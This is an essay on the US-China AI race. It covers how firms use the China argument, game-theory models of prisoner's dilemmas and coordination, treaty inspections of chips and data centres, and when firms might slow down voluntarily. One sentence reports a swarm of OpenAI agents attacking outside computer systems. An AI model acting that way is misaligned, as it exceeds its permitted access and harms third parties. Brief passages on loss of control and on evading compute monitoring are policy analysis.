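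However, a company can take the lead without a national plan to do so. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though their companies have invested far less in it than American firms. China's leaders also treat AI as a matter of national strength. In 2025 Xi Jinping called it a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. The published plans are some evidence that Beijing might accept a slower race to AGI, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies would fail to exploit an American delay.

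### What firms use the argument for

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, describing how Washington works. AI companies have used the China argument to support very different requests.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has used this objection to resist domestic rules. In 2024 it funded a website opposing California's SB 1047, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he mentions China, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), used the same tactic before the current AI boom, telling the Senate in 2018 that limits on innovation in areas such as facial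 recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

OpenAI has used the argument to seek public money. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times in support of requests that included faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules. Scale AI, which sells AI services to the American military, also warned that China was outspending America while pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget. It won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

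The argument helped Meta protect American open-weight models. Meta published the weights of its most advanced models, so it had more to lose than its rivals from rules that would make developers responsible for later misuse. It spent over $85 million on the American Edge Project, a lobbying group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The advertisements attacked regulation in general, but defeating it would also have left Meta free to keep publishing its models. There is a reasonable case for using the argument this way, because if American firms could not release open-weight models, people who wanted one would probably turn to Chinese models.

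Anthropic uses the argument to call for restrictions on foreign rivals. In July 2026 it asked for tighter export controls and accused Chinese companies of closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In a paper describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that America's task was largely to avoid wasting its advantage in computing power. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, also appeals to the rivalry with China, but it called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

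A firm may also use the argument differently as its aims change. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", citing America's technological leadership. Eighteen months later Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a slower race. In August 2025 Brockman of OpenAI helped launch a political fund that opposes policies which "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and in November 2026 he proposed shared limits on AI. These shifts could be opportunism, but they could also reflect new evidence. Amodei says he changed his mind because of faster AI progress since the summer of 2026 and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems.

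Companies' interest in the argument does not make it false. Restrictions on China, for example, serve both of Anthropic's stated aims. Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back. In the example, export controls that delayed the foreign lab by six months would cancel out the advantage it gained from a six-month American delay, as full pass-through would. Without an American delay, the same controls would raise the leader's chance of the prize from 47% to 53%. A leader could want the controls so that it can slow down without losing ground, or simply because they hurt a competitor.

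### How the slowdown calls look from China

Chinese officials and commentators mostly took the second view. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei asks America to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models while accepting that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

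The experts Qi interviewed saw little difference between the executives who want to slow down and the officials who refuse to, because they thought both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that the companies "want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, described the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. This is the charge of regulatory capture applied to countries, and Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cites both Stigler and David Sacks to support it.

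Most of these comments appeared in Chinese state media, and China's AI industry would gain if America loosened its controls. But the commentators are right that Amodei asks for both restraint and restrictions. He wants democratic countries to keep their lead while they slow down, so a Chinese reader could understand his proposal correctly and still see it as containment.

The distrust extends beyond officials. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. He keeps working on AI because other companies would carry on without him, which leaves him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American AI employees gave a similar reason in their petition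 for a common slowdown.

American talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who want restraint. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that America is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it fits the coordination game. If each country takes the other's words as proof that it will race, both will race, even if both would prefer to slow down.

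### Deregulation on both sides

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the China objection is self-defeating. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. When each country gives up oversight out of fear of the other, both end up more exposed to dangerous AI. He sees a similar tendency in China, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept strict content controls and mandatory security assessments.

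In Abiri's account, the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- The lead it buys must last. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Regulation must slow innovation substantially. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and cites research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
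- The extra speed must make the country safer. Abiri expects the opposite, with more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control.

The reply that leads do not last is a good answer to anyone who expects deregulation to secure permanent dominance. It is a weaker answer to the fear of falling behind, because a short delay could erase a lead that lasts only months. Slowing American developers also slows Chinese developers if the Chinese catch up by learning from them, but not if they catch up through their own research.

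The evidence on innovation has a similar limit. Environmental rules usually aim to make products cleaner, and firms can often comply without falling behind, but a mandatory waiting period is meant to slow firms down. Abiri's reply is therefore a stronger argument for testing and disclosure than for pacing.

Abiri's point about security is his strongest, since a catastrophe caused by a reckless race would also harm the winner. But it shows only that both countries would be better off if neither raced. He concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play", but in a prisoner's dilemma, a country that stops racing while the other continues gets the worst result.

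## The case for a limit agreed with China

If an American slowdown is dangerous because China would keep racing, the obvious remedy is an agreement that slows both countries. Such an agreement would have the same effect as full pass-through in the example of the unbound foreign lab. The difficulty is getting two rivals to sign it and comply.

### Whether racing pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the two governments' choice in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI. The first to do so receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's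 chance falls to *x*. If either or both accelerate, both lose an amount *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

Against a rival that keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. It therefore pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When this holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger than the left-hand side, it is a coordination game.

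Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of being first. The left-hand side is then 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the cost is 10, a country gets 70 by accelerating alone, 60 if both hold back, 50 if both accelerate and 30 if it alone holds back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 30, the four outcomes are worth 50, 60, 30 and 10, so a country does best to hold back if its rival does. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 20 whatever the cost, because the country bears that cost either way.

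Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so each can punish the other by accelerating from then on. In the example with a cost of 10, if AI brings no returns before AGI, holding back is worth 60. A country that cheats gets 70 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't, both countries race from then on, and the cheater gets 50. With a 20% chance of AGI in each round, cheating is worth 54 on average, so the agreement holds. With a 60% chance, cheating is worth 62, and the agreement fails. An agreement is easier to keep while AGI still seems distant, which is a reason to negotiate early. Cooperation is also easier if the slower pace brings better returns before AGI arrives.

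The threat of punishment works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments would need to be able to verify each other's conduct and to agree that the danger outweighs the prize.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that advocates of racing misjudge the payoffs. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. It then lowers the value of a mutual race to 1, because a race increases several dangers. For example, a country that was losing might start a preventive war, or someone might seize control of a powerful system and misuse it. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would not remove these dangers. A race also weakens safety research, since there is little point in testing a model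 for danger if competition prevents the developer from stopping when the model fails.

They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain lasting dominance. Such dominance could require a very large lead, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres before the lead grew large enough. AI that rapidly improved itself might create such a lead, but its owner would also be more likely to lose control of it.

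With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, since both choices are worth 3. But if the rival races, racing is still better, by 1 to 0. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race, so these payoffs alone do not show that racing is against its interest. That conclusion depends on two further arguments in the paper: that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and that cooperation brings its own benefits, such as joint safety research. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country would do better to hold back if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

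The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. In both, the game depends on how the danger of a race compares with the prize, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, works out where the dividing line falls. Suppose that winning is worth *W*, that losing control of AI costs *D*, and that the winner loses control with probability *q*. If neither country builds superintelligence, nothing changes. Building it alone then pays only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, or

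*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the risk of losing control rises above 10%. Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. The 10% threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country cannot lose to a rival that is not racing.

However, how bad it would be to lose the race does affect how much assurance a country needs. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20%, and loss of control is again nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country is better off holding back when it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival will too. If losing is four times as bad, that threshold rises to 67%. A government that greatly fears Chinese dominance could therefore agree that the race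 is a coordination game and still refuse to slow down without strict inspections.

Governments' beliefs about the danger also matter more than the actual danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Leaders who think this way would behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma even if they were not.

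### Why an agreement may run out of time

Inspections could sustain an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma, and Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates for how long. In the pause it models, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and the leader stays six months ahead. In the main scenario, the worldwide probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if they pause for one year and 2.3% if they pause for three. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period. If the other country's AI remains dangerous after that, the probability with a two-year pause is 79% instead of 7%.

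Gan uses illustrative payoffs in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond, and the rival gets 0.6.

1. Cheating is a gamble. If inspectors discover the secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and the cheat gets 1.0. If they do not, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.
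2. Inspectors have to reach that 32% before the follower's secret programme overtakes the leader. At the start of the pause, this takes 12 months.
3. Neither country will spend more on inspections than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At the cost Gan assumes, this pays for enough inspection to reach a 32% chance of discovery in 6.9 months, but no faster.
4. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months. A programme that starts later begins at the same level of capability but has more chips, so it catches up sooner. When it can do this in less than 6.9 months, adequate inspection costs more than the agreement is worth.

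| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up by cheating | Payoff from the agreement after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. An outside observer would see no warning, because the leader would still be six months ahead.

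The leader could also cheat. The 18.9-month figure is based on the assumption that the leader would always need 12 months of secret work to gain a decisive advantage. If growing computing power shortens this time as well, the agreement lasts only 12.4 months.

Stopping a country that cheats also takes much more inspection than deterring it from cheating. With a 32% chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take more than three times as much inspection as either country would pay for, even at the start of the pause.

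Gan considers several ways to make the agreement last longer. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8, close to the end of a planned three-year pause, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. The agreement lasts 14.8 months if the deceived country takes a month to restart its own programme, and 10.9 months if it takes two. Each side would therefore want to keep researchers and computers ready to resume work. If the two countries also commit to equal safety research, and inspectors can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

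The growth rate of computing power is just as important. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement again lasts only 10.9 months. By the same reasoning, if the countries also agreed to stop adding AI chips, a secret programme would never speed up, and the time limit in Gan's model would disappear.

### Why near equals find agreement harder

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because its research would not slow as the gap closed. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main scenario, which is more than either country would pay for. If inspections cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

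When the countries are also level in capability, any secret progress immediately puts a country that cheats ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a decisive lead is equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts 12.4 months, but if six months' worth is enough, the agreement cannot start.

However, a stronger leader does not always make agreement easier. In the main scenario, each country expects half the control over AI if both race. If the leader instead expects 55%, the follower has less to gain from pausing and more to gain from cheating, and the agreement lasts only 10.8 months. A larger lead would give American negotiators more time to respond to cheating, but it could also make China more tempted to cheat.

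Whether the agreement holds also depends on how dangerous a race would be. Greater danger gives both countries more reason to want a pause, but extreme danger makes the pause harder to enforce. The game's main payoffs assume that a mutual race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. With a 25% risk at full speed, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts about three days, or 5.3 months if inspections cost half as much. When Gan uses the 80% risk from the main scenario, racing is so dangerous that a country that discovered cheating would rather wait than restart. Its threat to restart is not credible until six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

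These dates may be too pessimistic, because Gan assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the leader during the pause. In the main scenario, even a leader that ignored the cheating for three years would finish first after restarting, because its research is much faster. If the decisive advantage comes from finishing first, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

### Plan A and the inspections it would need

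The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause. Under its Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in audited clusters, and research would be open to scrutiny.

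Suppose two equal countries pause for five years while computing power doubles every six months, and a country that cheats needs a lead equal to 12 months of progress. By Gan's formula, a country that started cheating after those five years would gain that lead in about 16 days. To deter it, inspections would have to cost about a thirteenth of what Gan assumes. This is only a rough guide, because the pause in Plan A would come at a more advanced stage than the one in Gan's scenario, but it suggests that a five-year agreement would have to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

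*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out what inspectors would need to enforce a halt. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Each government would have to let its rivals check that it had complied.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. A small number of factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But smugglers leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to open their military data centres to inspectors. If the two countries did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that they were off, but they would then lose the benefits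 of the AI systems they already had.

Research is harder to control. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 after five years, which a government could hide far more easily. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. There are few enough of them that other countries might notice if a secret project recruited them. Tracking researchers would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

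The timing of Plan A makes its inspections harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a country has trained a dangerous model, it may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop before anyone trains a model that can greatly speed up AI research. By the time AI matched the best human experts, such models would presumably exist. Plan A's inspectors would then have to monitor both what each country trained and how it used its existing models, including on small clusters.

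### Cheating and trust

Aschenbrenner considers an international treaty fanciful. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that any arms control agreement made during a close race would be "extremely unstable", because a few months' lead could be decisive and each side would fear that the other was about to break out of the agreement. He also finds little encouragement in climate treaties, which he thinks address a much easier problem.

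Hunter Ash, another critic quoted in the essay, objects to comparisons with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if attacked. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash also thinks a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce.

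Ash is right that responding after a rival has finished would be too late. But in Gan's model the deceived country responds earlier, restarting its own programme before the cheat gains a decisive lead. This depends on inspectors finding the secret programme soon enough. The model partly supports Aschenbrenner here, since at Gan's assumed costs, equal countries cannot sustain a pause if a six-month lead would be decisive.

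Climate treaties are a weaker comparison because nearly every country has to cut emissions, whereas a pause in frontier AI would at first need only two countries. Gan cites research that found cooperation easier when there are few players and they share a large stake. Although the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other, they limited their nuclear arsenals by agreeing on terms that each could check.

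However, inspections can also create distrust. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. An inspector in a Chinese data centre might learn something that helped American developers or the American military, and inspections of American data centres carry the same risk for the United States. Gan counts only the resources that inspections use, and so may understate the burden. Equipment that could distinguish training from everyday use without revealing much else would help, but Barnett warns that countries might find ways to fool it.

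It is also unclear how anyone would punish a violation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They also discuss a plan by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who think that countries could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence. This might buy time without a treaty. But if cyberattacks failed, the threat would depend on missile strikes against data centres, which could lead to nuclear war. Better algorithms would also eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving fewer obvious targets.

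### Where official talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to limit it. On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that officials had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these commitments. There was no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

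The details of the channel were still vague two months later. Bessent said that either country should be able to quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But on 17 November, before the next talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

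Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries. They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

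China has also promoted a wider forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its possible headquarters. It would promote cooperation on AI development and governance, a much broader task than inspecting data centres. American membership seems unlikely because Trump opposes global rules.

An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Regular talks might also help the governments reach a shared view of the danger, which Abraham and colleagues think cooperation requires. But neither would reveal a secret project, so they would give a government little of the assurance it would need before slowing down.

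American chip restrictions complicate the negotiations further. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new curbs on AI chips to test the improvement in relations. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Controls that halved the growth of its research capacity would lengthen that to 13.3 months, and halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's discoveries would lengthen it to 14.9. Either delay would give inspectors longer to find a secret programme. The United States could offer to relax its controls in return for inspections, but it would then have less time to respond if China cheated.

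## Whether firms can slow down without a law

A company can train its models more slowly without waiting for Congress or a treaty with China. If slowing down alone is realistic, firms that ask for a law while they keep racing look insincere, but if slowing down alone mostly lets a rival take the lead, asking for a law makes sense even for a firm that cares only about profit.

### The challenge and the reply

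The day after Amodei's September essay, David Sacks wrote that because Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also rejected two things the companies wanted: an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports a similar remark by the US vice president and observes that nobody seems willing to slow down.

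Sacks thinks that market pressure and product liability (the duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product) already discipline the companies. Europe relies on liability too. From 9 December its rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove the developer was careless. Liability gives a company a good reason to prevent harms it can pay for, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. If an accident did $20 trillion of damage, a developer worth $2 trillion could pay for at most a tenth of it.

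The firms reply that a pause by one of them would only change who leads. Amodei's account of his own company, Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is in tension with this. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one firm adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

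But a rival can copy many safety practices without losing much speed, which isn't true of a slowdown. Amodei's experience with recruits is therefore better evidence that firms will copy one another's risk reports than that they will copy a delay.

### When restraint holds without a law

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace by themselves. Each firm can raise its capability, *A*, at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

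A catastrophe can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Firm *i*'s profit per unit of time is e^(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *j* is its rival. The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, equal progress by the two firms raises both their profits. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*.

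One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. Suppose that two firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the hazard is 0.9 per unit of time whenever the leader is above the threshold. (In the paper's example the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, but a race from the threshold is worth the same as under a constant hazard of 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh call this figure the effective hazard.)

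If both firms pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow at a rate of *g*(α − β) = 0.5 and there is no danger. Each firm's payoff, per unit of its current profit, is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as discounting does. The payoff is then 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, so both firms would rather pace.

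Two cutoffs determine what the firms do:

- Racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of profits. If the effective hazard is lower than this, both firms prefer to race.
- A leader whose rival always races gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth when it slows to the speed of safety. This is a larger sacrifice, because the rival's progress hurts the leader whether it slows or not. Slowing down for a while pays only if the effective hazard is higher than this.

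In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting restraint is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms in the model would not want a common limit, so only a law would slow them down. The public might still want one, because the firms count their own lost profits but not everyone else's losses.

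At 0.9 the firms face something like the coordination game, so sincere firms could fail Sacks's test because each expects the other to race.

His challenge is strongest when the hazard is above 1.0. A leading developer that believes the hazard is that high, and can see what its rival is doing, has a selfish reason to slow down even if the rival never does. An executive who describes the danger as extreme but keeps racing at full speed has to explain why this reasoning does not apply.

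Faster safety research makes voluntary restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so a constant hazard of 0.9 is high enough to rule out racing. A government could therefore help by paying for safety research, without restricting anyone. But if the danger starts at zero and grows gradually as capability gets further ahead of safety, racing may remain a possible equilibrium even when safety research is very fast.

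Patience also helps when the danger grows over time, because a patient firm gives more weight to hazards late in a race. Pressure to impress investors could have the opposite effect. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

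### Why the leader has to wait

Firms rarely have equal capabilities, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model voluntary pacing requires the leader to let its rival catch up. In the paper's example, the leader has a capability of 0.20, which is the safety threshold, and the follower has 0.10. With this gap, the leader earns 35% more than the follower.

Suppose the leader slows to the speed of safety, 0.5, while the follower races at 1. The follower closes the gap of 0.1 in 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 units of time. Over that time, the leader's profit stays flat because the gain from its own progress exactly offsets the loss from its rival's, while the follower's profit rises by 35%.

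Whether waiting was worthwhile depends on what the follower does next.

1. The profit the leader earns during the wait is worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/3 = 0.1504.
2. Discounting reduces the value of everything after the wait to e^(−0.6) = 0.5488 of what it would be now.
3. If the follower keeps racing, the leader races too, which is worth 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.1892. The total is 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 from racing all along.
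4. If the follower paces once it is level, the second part is worth 0.5488 × 0.4 = 0.2195 and the total is 0.3699, so waiting was the better choice.

The leader therefore loses only about 0.005 by waiting if the follower does not pace after catching up, and gains 0.025 if it does. So the leader should wait if it sees more than a 17% chance that the follower will pace. This threshold is much lower than the 50% in the earlier coordination game because the leader loses little by giving up a small lead.

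Because a bigger lead is worth more, a leader that is far enough ahead would rather race forever than wait, even if it were sure that the follower would then pace. With the same numbers, this happens when the lead exceeds about 0.29, which means the leader earns over 2.4 times as much as its follower. Voluntary restraint is therefore most plausible among firms that are nearly level, as the top three American developers seem to be.

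A law could make both firms slow down immediately, so the leader would keep its lead. The paper's formulas give the following payoffs, each as a multiple of the firm's own current profit.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader waits, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| A law makes both pace at once | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Both firms prefer a law or a voluntary slowdown by the leader to a race, but the leader prefers the law and the follower would rather see the leader slow down on its own. A leader might therefore ask for a law even when it could slow down alone. Amodei is open about this in his September essay, where he wants pacing to give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The motive is partly selfish, but unlike in theories of regulatory capture, the follower also gains.

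The longer firms wait before slowing down, the less likely they are to do it voluntarily. If capability is already above the safety threshold, firms have to stop completely and remain in danger until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms would stop only if they were less than about 0.06 above the threshold. At full speed, they would pass that point 0.12 units of time after crossing the threshold, and each would then prefer to carry on. Amodei's essay suggests that safety may already lag behind capability, since he wants slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

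### Progress that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see its rival's progress immediately. In practice, AI companies usually see only the models their rivals release, and may not learn for months what those rivals are using internally.

Suppose two level firms could never observe each other, and each had to choose once and for all between pacing and racing. With the same numbers as before, the payoffs would be:

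| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. But if each can see what the other is doing, they can both keep pacing if each paces until its rival speeds up and then races forever. A firm that started to race would then get a payoff of 0.345 instead of 0.400, so neither has a reason to start.

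Fudenberg and Koh also study the cases in between, where a firm's new models become visible to its rival and start to affect profits and danger only after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats builds a secret lead during the lag and keeps it after its rival starts to race. The table shows what cheating is worth with a constant hazard of 0.9.

| Lag before the rival finds out | Payoff from cheating | Payoff from pacing |
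|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing lasts only if the lag is at most 0.61. If the hazard is 0.6, that limit falls to 0.09, because a firm that cheats then has less to fear from the race it starts. The model's unit of time doesn't correspond to a set number of months, so these figures only show how much more openness firms need when the danger is moderate.

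Secrecy also weakens the argument that firms would slow down by themselves if the danger were extreme. When there is a lag, both racing is a Nash equilibrium for two equally advanced firms, however high the hazard. Neither can make the world safer by slowing down alone, because the other still pushes the frontier forward. When the hazard is high, restraint by both is also an equilibrium, but the firms may not reach it.

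Rules that delay only the release of models could make this problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that the American government had suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls and forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. If a company keeps developing models during such a delay, the gap grows between the models it has and those its rivals can see.

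Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, and suggest embedding evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. But inspection has to cover every serious competitor. If evaluators work only at Anthropic, OpenAI can check that Anthropic is slowing down, but Anthropic can't check whether OpenAI is, and OpenAI could still gain from racing in secret. Rivals also have to trust the evaluator, and Sacks has questioned METR's independence.

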